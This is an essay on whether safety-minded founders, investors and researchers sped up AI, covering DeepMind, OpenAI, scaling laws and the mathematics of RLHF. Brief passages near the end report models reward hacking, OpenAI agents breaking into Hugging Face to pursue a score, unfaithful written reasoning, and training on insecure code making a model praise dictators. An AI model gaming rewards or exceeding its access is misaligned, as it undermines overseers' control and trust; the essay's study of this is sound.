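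Marks thinks that joining a lab to gain political leverage inside it is currently a weak plan. He expects employees to lose influence as AI takes over more of the research. At Anthropic, he says, many capabilities staff already care about safety, so one more adds little, and the leadership has generally responded to good arguments without pressure. He admits that the leadership may have tricked him into thinking so. His view is about the present, and a few worried employees may have mattered more when a lab was young. But if he is right, a recruit can no longer justify a capabilities job mainly by the influence it brings.

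Marks compares people in his position to engineers who improve weapons targeting during a war, hoping to spare civilians but knowing they also make their army more effective. Ngo liked the analogy and extended it. In his version, people trying to prevent the First World War warn so vividly about modern weapons in 1905 that several great powers set up research departments, and then go to work in them. They build targeting systems so accurate that investors put in hundreds of billions of dollars. Each engineer may still be sparing civilians, but the group can no longer tell its sincere members from those making excuses, and has lost its ability to oppose the war.

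### Investing in AI to pay for safety

Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic, defends investing in AI companies and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He gives three reasons. First, prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and he thinks venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic from the start if he hadn't. Second, the more money he has, the more he gives away. Third, his shares are likely to be worth most if AI advances quickly, which is also when his giving is needed most.

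Tallinn's investment in Anthropic may be the best example of involvement that did good that wouldn't have happened otherwise, while any harm would have happened anyway. If an ordinary investor would have bought the same shares at the same price, Tallinn's purchase didn't speed up Anthropic. It only meant that the profits would go to safety research instead of to that investor's other projects.

Investors bring more than money, however. Tallinn believes that Anthropic's founders didn't want venture capitalists' desire for profit to shape their early strategy, and he acknowledges that having investors known to care about safety may have helped the company recruit. If it did, an ordinary investor could have supplied the same money without helping Anthropic recruit in this way.

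Tallinn also concedes that critics have a fair point under functional decision theory, under which people should choose as if they were setting the policy for everyone who reasons as they do. He notes that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute have followed policies similar to his, so these investors are in much the same position as the three chatbot teams.

Tallinn cited Wei Dai, who had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, as an example of this reasoning. But Dai replied that he doesn't rely on the theory here and doubts that different people's decisions are linked closely enough for it to matter. He declined because he didn't want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans, take part in something he thought increased the risk, or become biased in the company's favor. None of these reasons depends on whether another investor would have stepped in. Tallinn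 was also worried about signaling approval, and he spoke to Yudkowsky about it around the time he invested. He says a world in which he had declined doesn't look obviously better to him, though the difference may still show up later.

The same bias could spread to the people he and other shareholders fund. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* expects donors who made their money from Anthropic to provide much more funding for AI safety very soon. That could pay for a great deal of research, including some that Anthropic would never fund itself. But a commenter on *What just happened?* predicts that the money will go to people who already have status or who court the donors, and that young researchers will follow it because they need jobs. Safety researchers who depend on money made from AI companies may find it harder to say that those companies should stop.

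## Whether DeepMind and OpenAI needed their risk-minded founders and backers

Tallinn defends his Anthropic shares by saying that ordinary investors would otherwise have bought them. That is easy to believe of Anthropic, which well-known researchers started in 2021, but harder to believe of DeepMind in 2010, when hardly anyone with money took AGI seriously. OpenAI in 2015 falls somewhere in between. If these labs, or others as good, would have appeared at about the same time anyway, their safety-motivated founders and backers did little to speed up AI.

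### DeepMind's first investor

Shane Legg was warning about AI before he co-founded DeepMind. In his 2008 doctoral thesis, he wrote that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, he called AI his number one risk for the century, followed closely by an engineered pathogen. He also worried that once other people agreed with him, large companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race. At the end of that year, he repeated his forecast for human-level AI, with 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the average.

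Legg therefore thought AI was both very dangerous and fairly near. But he had also wanted to understand intelligence for years, so fear may not have been his reason for founding DeepMind. He fits the definition of a safety-motivated recruit less neatly than Amodei does, and Hassabis fits it less well still. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong essay on Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, Hassabis thinks of himself as a pure scientist and was never part of the crowd that expected a technological singularity. But he shared one of its assumptions, that AI would be safest if a single project built it. He imagined gathering elite scientists at a secluded research center, rather like the Manhattan Project.

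DeepMind's founders Legg and Hassabis needed money for an idea that few investors would listen to. When Legg helped to popularize the term AGI in the early 2000s, talking about it "would put you on the lunatic fringe", according to *Shane Legg*, an online biography. In 2010 he took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran for people who expected superhuman AI. According to the Millicosm newsletter's *Book Review*, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky there, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to the investor Peter Thiel, who became DeepMind's first backer. Yudkowsky now regards the founding of OpenAI, which was set up to rival DeepMind, as a disaster.

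Thiel was then one of the main donors to AI safety, but according to the LessWrong essay, he invested in DeepMind partly because it was a contrarian bet. He was unenthusiastic about its location and, according to the AI Book Review newsletter's *Book Review*, compared investing in British AI to investing in Cambodia. By late 2012 he had decided not to invest more, because DeepMind had become too expensive and, in his view, too mainstream.

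So the safety community supplied the introduction, and a donor to its causes supplied the money, though fear of AI was not his main reason. That is still a form of dependence, because an investor who enjoys unpopular ideas has to hear about them from someone, and in 2010 there were few places to pitch AGI to a billionaire and be taken seriously.

Thiel's change of mind suggests this scarcity didn't last long. In 2012 a neural network built by Geoffrey Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and Google bought their tiny company the next year. If Thiel had said no in 2010, Hassabis and Legg might have found another backer two or three years later, or taken jobs at Google. They would have lost some time, and perhaps the chance to hire a team before the big companies began bidding for the same people.

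DeepMind's later investors were easier to replace. Jaan Tallinn has corrected the impression that he funded the company from the start. His fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 percent. He argues that other investors would have taken his place, which is convincing for a stake of that size. Elon Musk said in 2014 that he had invested to keep an eye on AI rather than to make a return. His money probably made little difference either, but the LessWrong essay reports that he boasted about the investment to Larry Page, Google's co-founder, and that this possibly helped prompt Google, one of the richest companies in the world, to buy DeepMind.

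### The sale to Google and its safety terms

By 2013 DeepMind was short of money, and Hassabis disliked spending his time raising it. Google, Facebook and Musk all wanted to buy the company. Facebook offered more than Google, but Hassabis turned Mark Zuckerberg down because Zuckerberg didn't see AI as more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk's bid looked doubtful without Thiel's support. Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. Reported prices ranged from $400 million to $650 million.

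The bidding for DeepMind is some of the best evidence that AI would have attracted large sums whatever the safety community did. By January 2014, two of the biggest technology companies were competing to buy the London laboratory, which had no product. But they were bidding for an existing team, and DeepMind had spent three years showing that such a team was worth having.

DeepMind's founders used their bargaining position to ask Google for safeguards. Google agreed to set up an ethics board, to leave DeepMind some independence and to keep it in London. The founders also wanted their technology kept out of military use. Mustafa Suleyman, the third founder, pushed hardest for the board.

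Most of these safeguards had little effect. *Google DeepMind*, an online encyclopedia article, records that neither Google nor DeepMind would reveal who sat on the ethics board. DeepMind opened an ethics research unit in 2017, with Nick Bostrom among its advisers, but the unit couldn't stop a product launch. In 2021 DeepMind's leaders told their staff that years of talks with Google about a more independent legal structure had failed. In 2023 Google merged the lab with Google Brain, its other main AI group, though DeepMind kept its London headquarters. Google's published AI principles had included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, which the company dropped in 2025.

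Only Google could enforce its own promises. After the sale, DeepMind's founders could only argue or resign, and they would have had to leave their work behind if they resigned.

The safety board may even have contributed to the race. In 2015 Hassabis invited Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman to a meeting of the board at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, where they heard DeepMind's plans. Within months both men were backing OpenAI. In Mallaby's telling, they had used what they heard to double-cross Hassabis. This is Hassabis's side of the story. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis* notes that Mallaby spent more than thirty hours talking to him. Musk had feared Google's AI for some time and hardly needed the meeting to learn that DeepMind was ambitious. Still, by backing OpenAI, two people invited to help supervise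 a single careful project helped end the plan for one.

### OpenAI as an answer to Google

The founders' own emails are the best record of how OpenAI began. OpenAI published some of them in 2024, and more came out as exhibits in Musk's lawsuit, which accuses OpenAI and Altman of abandoning the company's charitable mission. A court can rule on that accusation without deciding whether somebody else would have built a similar lab, but the emails bear on that question because they record what the founders believed about it before they had anything to defend.

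In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI under Y Combinator, the startup investor he ran, with the technology belonging to the world through a nonprofit. A month later he sent a fuller plan that made safety a "first-class requirement", and Musk agreed to all of it. Altman had already written on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

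He started from the premise that AI couldn't be stopped and concluded that it mattered a great deal who built it. Both can be true only if a new lab can change who builds AI first without much changing when it is built. He didn't address in the email how Google might respond to a rival.

The public announcement that December was gentler. OpenAI would be a nonprofit that advanced AI for everyone's benefit without needing to make money, and it would encourage its researchers to publish. Its backers, including Thiel, had committed $1 billion. Musk had suggested that figure, telling Altman that $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and that he would cover whatever others didn't provide. He never had to keep that promise in full. By OpenAI's account, the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else.

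Fear of DeepMind continued to motivate Musk after OpenAI's launch. In early 2016 he wrote to his co-founders that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress and that it would be very bad news if it won. As it became clear that the work would cost billions, he sought control of OpenAI. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to Ngo on LessWrong, notes that the other leaders refused and that Musk left in February 2018. Two of those leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, had told him that they shared his fear of Hassabis creating an AI dictatorship, and that giving Musk the means to create one would therefore be a bad idea.

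OpenAI would not have existed in the form it took without DeepMind. Thiel's first investment therefore looks more important, because it helped produce both labs. Adding together estimates of how much each lab sped up AI would count some of the effect twice, since part of OpenAI's effect is also DeepMind's.

### Alexander's objection

Six days after OpenAI was announced, the blogger Scott Alexander published *Should AI Be Open?*, one of the few early criticisms of the lab from within the AI safety community. He asked readers to imagine a careful scientist and a careless one, both close to building superhuman AI. The careless one can move faster by skipping safety work, so the careful one's best hope is a lead long enough to do that work. Alexander argued that if every lab publishes its results, nobody has a lead and the careless scientist finishes first.

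OpenAI's founders wanted to keep AI from belonging to one powerful company. Alexander replied that they were assuming a superintelligence's owner could control it. If nobody yet knows how to do that, sharing it widely means more people could lose control of it. His argument was strongest if AI would advance very quickly from roughly human intelligence to far beyond it. He accepted that openness might be reasonable if the transition were slow, because people would have time to notice mistakes.

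OpenAI's founders read the essay. Someone sent it to Musk, and in January 2016 Sutskever summarized its argument for the others and largely accepted it. He wrote that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built. It was fine not to share the science, he added, though sharing it helped with recruitment in the meantime, and Musk replied, "Yup."

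OpenAI became much less open, beginning in 2019 when it held back the full GPT-2. That removed part of Alexander's objection, but not the part most relevant to acceleration, because even a secretive lab gives its rivals a competitor to beat. Sutskever's email also suggests that openness had helped OpenAI hire people away from Google, so the policy Alexander thought dangerous may have helped the lab get started.

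### Open Philanthropy's $30 million

OpenAI already had famous backers and a strong staff when Open Philanthropy announced a three-year, $30 million grant to the lab in March 2017. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board.

In its published explanation, Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit of funding OpenAI to come from the partnership, above all from the chance to influence how the lab handled safety and governance. Its case didn't depend on OpenAI needing the money. It said it had disagreed with how OpenAI first described the risks, especially the emphasis on distributing AI widely, but no longer knew of any clear disagreement. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

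The money mattered more than this reasoning implies. OpenAI spent roughly $30 million in 2017, so a grant of $10 million a year would have covered about a third of that. The full grant was also more than a fifth of everything the nonprofit raised, by OpenAI's own totals. The lab would probably have survived without it, since Hoffman and others were also giving and Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. But with a third less to spend, OpenAI would have hired fewer people and bought less computing power in the years when it was deciding what to scale up.

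In return, Open Philanthropy gained influence over OpenAI through Karnofsky's seat on the board, which he left in 2021. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year, and in November 2023 she was one of four directors who voted to remove Altman. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The *Timeline of AI safety* records that some people saw this as a failure for AI safety. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him but couldn't keep him out when employees and investors wanted him to stay.

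Karnofsky's board seat may still have been useful, since directors can prevent things that outsiders never hear about, and he had four years to do so. But Open Philanthropy had justified the grant mainly by influence, and when the board later used its greatest power by firing Sam Altman, he was reinstated within days.

### Would equals have appeared?

The argument that frontier AI would have advanced without DeepMind's and OpenAI's risk-minded founders and backers starts with the laboratories that were not founded out of fear of AI. Google began Google Brain in 2011 because neural networks were useful to its business. Facebook opened its AI laboratory in 2013 under Yann LeCun, who has never accepted the safety community's arguments. In 2017, a group at Google that wanted better machine translation published the Transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all of today's language models.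 With that design public and chips getting cheaper, someone else would very likely have tried making language models much bigger.

Later history seems to support this. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* cites an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many capability tests into one score. In July 2024, a Meta model that anyone could download was one point behind Anthropic's best. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, came close to the leaders in January 2025, and Musk's xAI matched one of OpenAI's strongest models that July. If three outsiders could catch up so fast, the safety-minded labs can't have had much that others couldn't reproduce.

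But Meta and DeepSeek had an easier task than the first labs, because other companies had already shown that very large language models worked, roughly how to train them and how much money the models could make. In 2015 nobody knew any of this. xAI is even weaker evidence that risk-minded founders were unnecessary, since its founder had also co-founded OpenAI and had been warning about AI for a decade.

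The founding idea seems to have been rare even inside DeepMind. Ngo, who joined the lab in 2018, recalls in *What just happened?* that Legg had recently started two teams, one to work on the safety of AGI and one to build it. Both took AGI unusually seriously for DeepMind, and both had trouble hiring. The AGI team consisted mostly of research engineers because few of DeepMind's research scientists wanted to work on the subject. In 2019 Jan Leike gave the safety team a talk arguing that AGI might be about six years away. Ngo's impression is that almost nobody else at DeepMind except Legg sympathized with this view. If belief in AGI was that rare at a company founded to build it, it was probably rarer at Facebook.

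Google's record also suggests that having the Transformer did not guarantee that a company would exploit it. Google had the inventors, the chips and the money, but it let a much smaller company get ahead. The LessWrong essay on Mallaby's book describes tension around 2017 between Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who comes across as a little shortsighted about AI's potential. DeepMind also underestimated the gains from scale and fell behind for a while.

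Rivalry is the other reason to think the recruits mattered. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime." Google had had ideas and computing power for years, but it moved slowly until OpenAI, which began as an attempt to make AI safer, threatened its business.

Mallaby leans toward thinking a race was inevitable. The LessWrong essay doubts it, and argues that his own evidence suggests Altman and Musk started one for reasons unrelated to China, the rival people most often cite. It adds that hostile countries have cooperated to limit nuclear weapons. Musk's hostility to Google came partly from a late-night argument at a party, where Page reportedly called him a speciesist for worrying that AI might replace humanity. That quarrel could easily not have happened. A race might still have started without it, because people have many chances to fall out over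 a technology this valuable. But if one had started over something else in 2020, there would have been more time beforehand.

### Hao's claim and Ngo's objection

Karen Hao goes much further in *Empire of AI*, calling everything OpenAI did "the opposite of inevitable". She thinks the race could have started nowhere else because of OpenAI's billionaire backing, its unusual ideology, and Altman's drive, connections and talent for raising money. She takes her general view of technology from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who conclude from a thousand years of history that technologies aren't inevitable, and that the ability to advance them depends on a collective belief that they are worth advancing.

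The blog post *Empires of AI by Karen Hao thoughts* calls this reasoning confused, and the reasoning does have a gap. Even if a technology may need people to believe in it, it may not need any particular people. By 2015, many people in Silicon Valley believed AI was worth advancing. Fewer believed that AGI might come soon from doing ordinary machine learning on a far larger scale, and Hao's argument holds only if that belief stayed inside OpenAI.

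Ngo agrees with Hao that safety arguments backfired at the labs, but he thinks she doesn't take Moore's law seriously enough. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and people also use the term loosely for the falling price of computing. As that price falls, an ordinary company, and later a university, will be able to afford an experiment that only a billionaire's laboratory can afford this year.

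How much later other laboratories would have built giant language models without OpenAI depends on how much money they would have risked. Suppose that training a convincing model costs $8 million in 2020, and that the boldest company other than OpenAI would risk only $2 million on such an odd idea. If the cost halves every two years, it falls to $2 million in 2024. Better algorithms would shorten the wait, and so would one Google executive willing to spend the full amount in 2021. Ngo's objection therefore refutes the claim that giant models could only have come from OpenAI. It doesn't settle whether OpenAI brought them forward by six months or by four years, and a four-year speedup would be enough to support most of the critics' claims.

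### How many years?

The only estimate for the whole safety community is an upper limit of two to four years, which one of Ngo's critics gave without explaining how they reached it. The critic didn't say whether this was a delay to ChatGPT, to the models of 2026 or to AI that could cause a catastrophe. These delays could be very different, because companies that start late can copy others and use cheaper chips. A three-year delay to the first popular chatbot might shrink to one year by the time AI becomes dangerous.

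How long others took to follow OpenAI gives a rough estimate of how much it sped up progress. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, and within about a year companies in China and South Korea had trained language models of similar size. That one-year gap probably underestimates OpenAI's effect, because those companies had read the GPT-3 paper. Without it, they might have waited much longer to spend money on models that large.

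Even without OpenAI, its staff could have worked on AI elsewhere. Sutskever left Google Brain to help found OpenAI, although Google offered him a great deal of money to stay. If he had accepted, one of the strongest believers in scale would have worked at the company that invented the Transformer and owned far more computing power than OpenAI did. Google might then have built something like GPT-3 in 2020 or 2021. Or its managers might have treated the project as an expensive curiosity, as large companies often do, and kept the result private.

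## Why safety researchers pushed for larger language models

Some of the people at OpenAI who pushed hardest for large language models worked on safety, and they gave safety reasons for wanting the models. When Geoffrey Irving arrived in 2017, Paul Christiano was already designing alignment methods in which AI systems would reason in words. People can't write their values down as a formula, but they can say which of two answers is better, explain why, and object to a bad argument. To teach a model this way, researchers needed one that could understand and respond to what people said.

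They didn't have one. Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that Christiano and Alec Radford, who later developed the first GPT model, tried training a language model with human feedback that summer, and it didn't work. In Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, Irving recalls struggling to get models to follow instructions until the team thought, "OK, let's just make the language models stronger."

Dario Amodei gave Karen Hao the same reason in 2019. He wanted a model that people could give feedback to and that was strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences" (Hao's book, quoted in *What just happened?*). He also told her that nobody knew what AGI would look like or when it would arrive, so OpenAI looked for weaker systems to practice on that posed some of the same difficulties. Hao points out that this reasoning assumes AGI is coming anyway. If it isn't, building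 ever stronger systems for practice may bring it about.

Amodei and Irving both wanted bigger models, but they disagreed about how safe those models would be. Irving remembers sketching the disagreement on a blackboard in 2018 or 2019. Amodei thought a model trained on many examples of good behavior would keep behaving well as it grew. Irving expected a sharp change somewhere between human and superhuman ability, where the training examples would no longer be a reliable guide.

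### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

Researchers usually measure a language model's size in parameters, the adjustable numbers it learns in training. GPT-1, mainly Radford and Ilya Sutskever's project, had 117 million in 2018. GPT-2, which Amodei pushed for, had 1.5 billion in 2019, according to Longterm Wiki. Greg Brockman calls the decision not to open-source GPT-2 the "canonical moment" when OpenAI accepted that publishing everything might be unwise. "There's no undo button for open source," he says in Tech Brew's *On OpenAI’s 5th birthday, we chatted with co-founder Greg Brockman* (2020). Amodei told the investment firm a16z that GPT-2 convinced him scaling would keep working.

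The next step was to measure how much a bigger model would gain. Jared Kaplan, Amodei and several colleagues trained models of many sizes and recorded each one's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word. A scaling law is a formula fitted to results like these, which researchers can use to predict the loss of a model they haven't built yet. In their paper, published in January 2020, the law for model size was roughly

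L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

where L is the loss and N the number of parameters, provided the model has enough text to learn from. Making a model ten times larger cuts its loss by about 16 percent. The largest model in the study was about the size of GPT-2, for which the formula gives a loss of about 2.3. At 175 billion parameters it gives about 1.6, which is 30 percent lower.

In a statement to the US Senate, Kaplan later described the finding as a way to make AI predictably smarter by enlarging it and giving it more data. That was useful to anyone deciding whether to pay for a model a hundred times larger. But the law predicts only how well a model guesses words. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, an online essay, points out that the law doesn't directly give a model's scores on other tasks. So safety researchers couldn't use it to predict when a model would be able to discuss ethics or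 deceive the person it was talking to.

OpenAI published GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. Amodei led the effort to train it on 10,000 of Nvidia's V100 chips. He and other members of the team later left to start Anthropic, where they published *Core Views on AI Safety*, which gives the scaling laws as part of their justification for training GPT-3. Ngo understands that, besides better safety research, Amodei also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China.

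Many researchers were unimpressed. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern recalls them scoffing at the waste of training such a large model for moderate gains on standard tests. Gwern was one of the few outsiders who immediately recognized the important result, that the gains hadn't tapered off. The researchers' reaction fits Ngo's claim that people who took AGI seriously had a head start in building it.

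### Who supported scaling

Mallaby writes that the scaling favored by Amodei, Irving and Christiano set off a destabilizing race. Christiano disputes his part in this. He told Ngo that he didn't support scaling up GPT-2, and Ngo believes he opposed the strategy inside OpenAI while Irving backed it. If so, the safety case for larger models failed to persuade OpenAI's best-known alignment theorist, though outsiders didn't know this because he hadn't said so publicly.

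Ngo also retracted a criticism of Amodei. He had praised people who kept dangerous ideas to themselves and written that Amodei, by contrast, wouldn't hold back even the scaling-laws paper. A commenter on *What just happened?* replied that OpenAI had kept the results private for about six months. Another had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing them. Ngo admitted that he had inferred Amodei's support for publication from Amodei's position as team leader and senior author. He still finds it odd that a paper would come out against its team leader's wishes, and suspects the source was too charitable.

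A company may also hide a valuable result from its competitors, so the delay doesn't show that OpenAI was being careful. A passage quoted in Issawiki's *Hardware-driven vs software-driven progress* describes an OpenAI team called "Foresight", which tested how far more data and computing power could take existing methods. Its results confirmed the leaders' instinct to bet everything on computing power. Secrecy may have slowed other labs for six months, but OpenAI had the results during that time, and it published GPT-3 only four months after the paper.

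### Did safety research need models this large?

Larger models made some safety research possible. In the interview *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (Filan, 2022), Irving discussed work at DeepMind that used language models to find flaws in language models and trained them to support their claims with citations. Both require a model that can write a coherent paragraph.

Other research needed no language model. Irving's main proposal for supervising advanced AI was debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges, in the hope that honesty is the winning strategy. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes tested the idea with human debaters, who argued about the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who hadn't seen the context. She found and fixed several ways for the dishonest side to win, then found one she couldn't fix. The dishonest debater would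 give an argument so long and complicated that neither debater could locate the mistake in it. If the honest debater said that it was wrong somewhere, the other would reply that a real flaw should be easy to point out. Irving says researchers still have no good solution, and he thinks the same problem could affect every method that uses AI to help supervise AI.

Models also remain too weak for the experiments Irving would most like to run. Two people can debate for hours, but he says that when today's models argue back and forth, their accuracy deteriorates badly after a few turns. This research was a reason to build stronger models in 2019, and it could still be one in 2026. Because a better model would always allow a better experiment, the same reasoning could justify building ever stronger models, including one too dangerous to experiment on.

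Some of the research could have been done with much smaller models. In 2022, OpenAI got good results from training an InstructGPT model with human feedback that had 1.3 billion parameters, slightly fewer than GPT-2. Researchers who needed a model like GPT-3 could have used it without the lab publishing a paper about it or selling it to customers. But a lab that did neither would have had trouble paying for 10,000 chips, so the research and the business were hard to separate in practice.

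It is also unclear how much the safety argument influenced OpenAI. Brockman recalls that the founders' technical plan in November 2015 was to solve reinforcement learning, solve unsupervised learning (learning from raw data, as language models do) and then gradually take on harder things. Radford and Sutskever had begun the GPT series without relying on Amodei's reasons. Without the safety argument, they would probably still have built larger models, but perhaps more slowly, and with a safety team that had more reason to object.

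### Irving takes the argument to DeepMind

At DeepMind, by contrast, the few people who thought seriously about how to reach AGI mostly believed that an AI system would need a body of some kind, if only a virtual one. Legg's AGI team trained agents to control characters in simulations. For a while it was developing a huge game world called Gaia, in which agents would hunt and eat one another in imitation of evolution, though Ngo doesn't think anything came of it. Hassabis thought language was of limited value to a system that had no experience of the things words refer to. The lab paid little attention to GPT-1 or even GPT-2.

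Irving had already disputed this view in writing. In 2018 he told Amodei that he would write a document arguing that language is enough to get to AGI, and he finished it in early 2019. He argued that people have experience of the world and have put much of what they know into words, so a model can learn it from those words. He also drew on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which became the best player in the world by combining intuition about good moves with explicit calculation. Irving thought a language model could supply both the intuition and the written reasoning, and that reinforcement learning could then strengthen the ways of reasoning that worked.

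By Mallaby's account, Irving's arrival at DeepMind "tipped the balance". He reproduced the paper for his new colleagues and urged them to catch up. He wasn't free to tell them that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times larger than GPT-2, but he spoke with the authority of someone who had seen OpenAI from the inside.

In 2020 Irving and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, which reached 280 billion parameters. *Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021) announced Gopher in December 2021 and presented stronger language models as a promising route to advanced AI that people could use safely. After Gopher, Irving left further scaling to others and turned to the chatbot Sparrow.

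Irving probably sped up DeepMind's entry into language models by no more than a year or so. OpenAI published GPT-3 in the same year that he started Gopher, and a lab as ambitious as DeepMind could hardly have ignored it for long. But Irving, a safety researcher, had changed jobs and given OpenAI's closest rival a reason to compete and a good idea of how to do it.

Explaining his later move to the UK government's AI Security Institute, Irving wrote that technical safety work inside labs makes AI safer but also speeds up its development. He had hoped the benefit would outweigh the harm, and he still thought the arguments for this were often correct, but he "found them uneasy to live in day to day." Ngo considers this the closest Irving has come to publicly reckoning with his own part in the history.

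By 2026 Irving was saying that the right time to slow AI down had already passed. He told 80,000 Hours that many safety researchers should leave the labs for governments, because the labs already have a lot of them and one more would add less there. He thinks it would probably be bad if they all left. His advice is about where people are most useful now, and it doesn't imply that he was wrong to build Gopher.

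### Were language models a safer kind of AI?

Ngo remembers people at DeepMind also arguing that language models were a safer path to AGI than the agents DeepMind was training in simulated worlds, so speeding up language models would be good for safety. Ngo doesn't remember who came up with this argument.

Those agents learned by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and receives a reward when it does well. An agent that learns everything this way may adopt any strategy that earns reward, and its thinking may be nothing like a person's. In a world like Gaia, the successful strategies would have included hunting the other agents. A language model instead begins by imitating people, so it picks up their concepts and much of their manner. It can also write out its reasoning in words that people can check.

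Marks, who shares this view of language models, notes that many researchers credit the fairly good behavior of today's models to the human-like characters they learn from text. Irving suggests this might help because people's traits tend to go together, and a model learns these patterns from what people write. Training it to behave well in one area can therefore improve its behavior in others. Bad behavior spreads too. When Owain Evans and other researchers trained a model to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws, it also began to praise dictators.

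Irving has less faith in readable reasoning. He says he often guesses the answer to a question and then talks as if he had worked it out. A model can do this too, so its written reasoning may be a justification it made up afterward. Training can also accidentally make the reasoning harder to follow. David Africa, a researcher at the AI Security Institute, found that teaching models to be consistent could have this effect, though a lighter form of training seems to avoid it.

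The biggest change since 2020 is that developers have brought reinforcement learning back. OpenAI used it to train o1, released in 2024, to reason at length before answering, and other labs soon did the same. In 2025 xAI used nearly as much computing power on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on teaching it to predict text. Models trained this way still start from human writing, but far more of their training teaches them what earns a reward. Sometimes they learn to get the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Irving says that labs have tried very hard to eliminate it but that the models they release still do it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face similarly pursued the score.

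Ngo doubts that people at the labs ever believed the argument. He writes in *What just happened?* that anyone afraid of reinforcement learning should have been very reluctant to pioneer its use on language models. Yet safety researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all built larger language models and then applied RLHF to them. Irving, at least, can't have seen language models as a way to avoid reinforcement learning, since he expected the two together to lead to AGI. But the argument could still have been sincere, because RLHF adjusts a model that has already learned to imitate people. A researcher might reasonably accept that while fearing an agent that had learned everything from rewards.

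A bigger difficulty is that DeepMind's agents may not have been close to AGI. Marks's comparison favors language models if both routes would have reached AGI at about the same time. But Gaia seems to have failed, and Ngo thinks language models were a crucial bottleneck on AI progress, which the labs then removed. If simulated agents would have taken until 2040 to reach AGI, the people who promoted language models brought about a safer kind of AI but left the world perhaps ten fewer years to prepare for it.

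## How human-feedback training went from safety research to ChatGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more story assignments. It had learned to predict the next words of web pages, where one writing exercise may well follow another. A copy of GPT-3 that the researchers had trained with human feedback wrote the story when given the same request. The researchers picked this prompt because it showed the difference well, but GPT-3's users generally did have to word their requests carefully to get what they wanted.

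OpenAI's alignment team had trained that copy with RLHF, and ChatGPT, released eight months later, used the same method. Critics of the safety-motivated recruits cite RLHF as the clearest case of safety work that sped up AI development. Whether they are right depends on how much RLHF added to ChatGPT and how soon someone else would have developed it.

### Turning preferences into a score

RLHF starts with people's choices between answers. A model writes two answers to the same request and a person picks one. After collecting thousands of these comparisons, researchers train a second neural network, called the reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and the gap between two scores determines the predicted chance that a person would prefer answer A to answer B:

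P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. For each comparison, the reward model's loss, a measure of its error, is

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

where r_w is the score of the answer the person chose and r_l the score of the one they rejected. Training adjusts the reward model to make the average loss as small as possible.

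Suppose someone asks why the sky is blue, and the reward model gives 1.5 to a clear explanation and 0.5 to a rambling one. That one-point gap means a predicted 73 percent chance that a person will prefer the clear explanation. If the person chooses the clear one, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the person chooses the rambling one, the loss is 1.31, and training corrects the two scores about 2.7 times as strongly.

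In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. But the reward model has seen only a limited range of answers, and its scores for strange ones may be badly wrong. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with:

R = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the request and y is the answer. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives it, and β sets the size of the penalty.

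Say β is 0.1, and the model has become 20 times as likely as before to give the clear explanation. The penalty is 0.30, which leaves a reward of 1.20. Suppose an answer stuffed with compliments scores 2.0 because the reward model's training data contained nothing like it. The starting model would almost never write this answer, so the trained model would have to become, say, 100,000 times as likely to write it. The penalty would then be 1.15 and the reward 0.85, so the clear explanation would still have the higher reward. If β were only 0.02, the answer stuffed with compliments would have the higher reward, 1.77 to 1.44.

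### Backflips in under an hour

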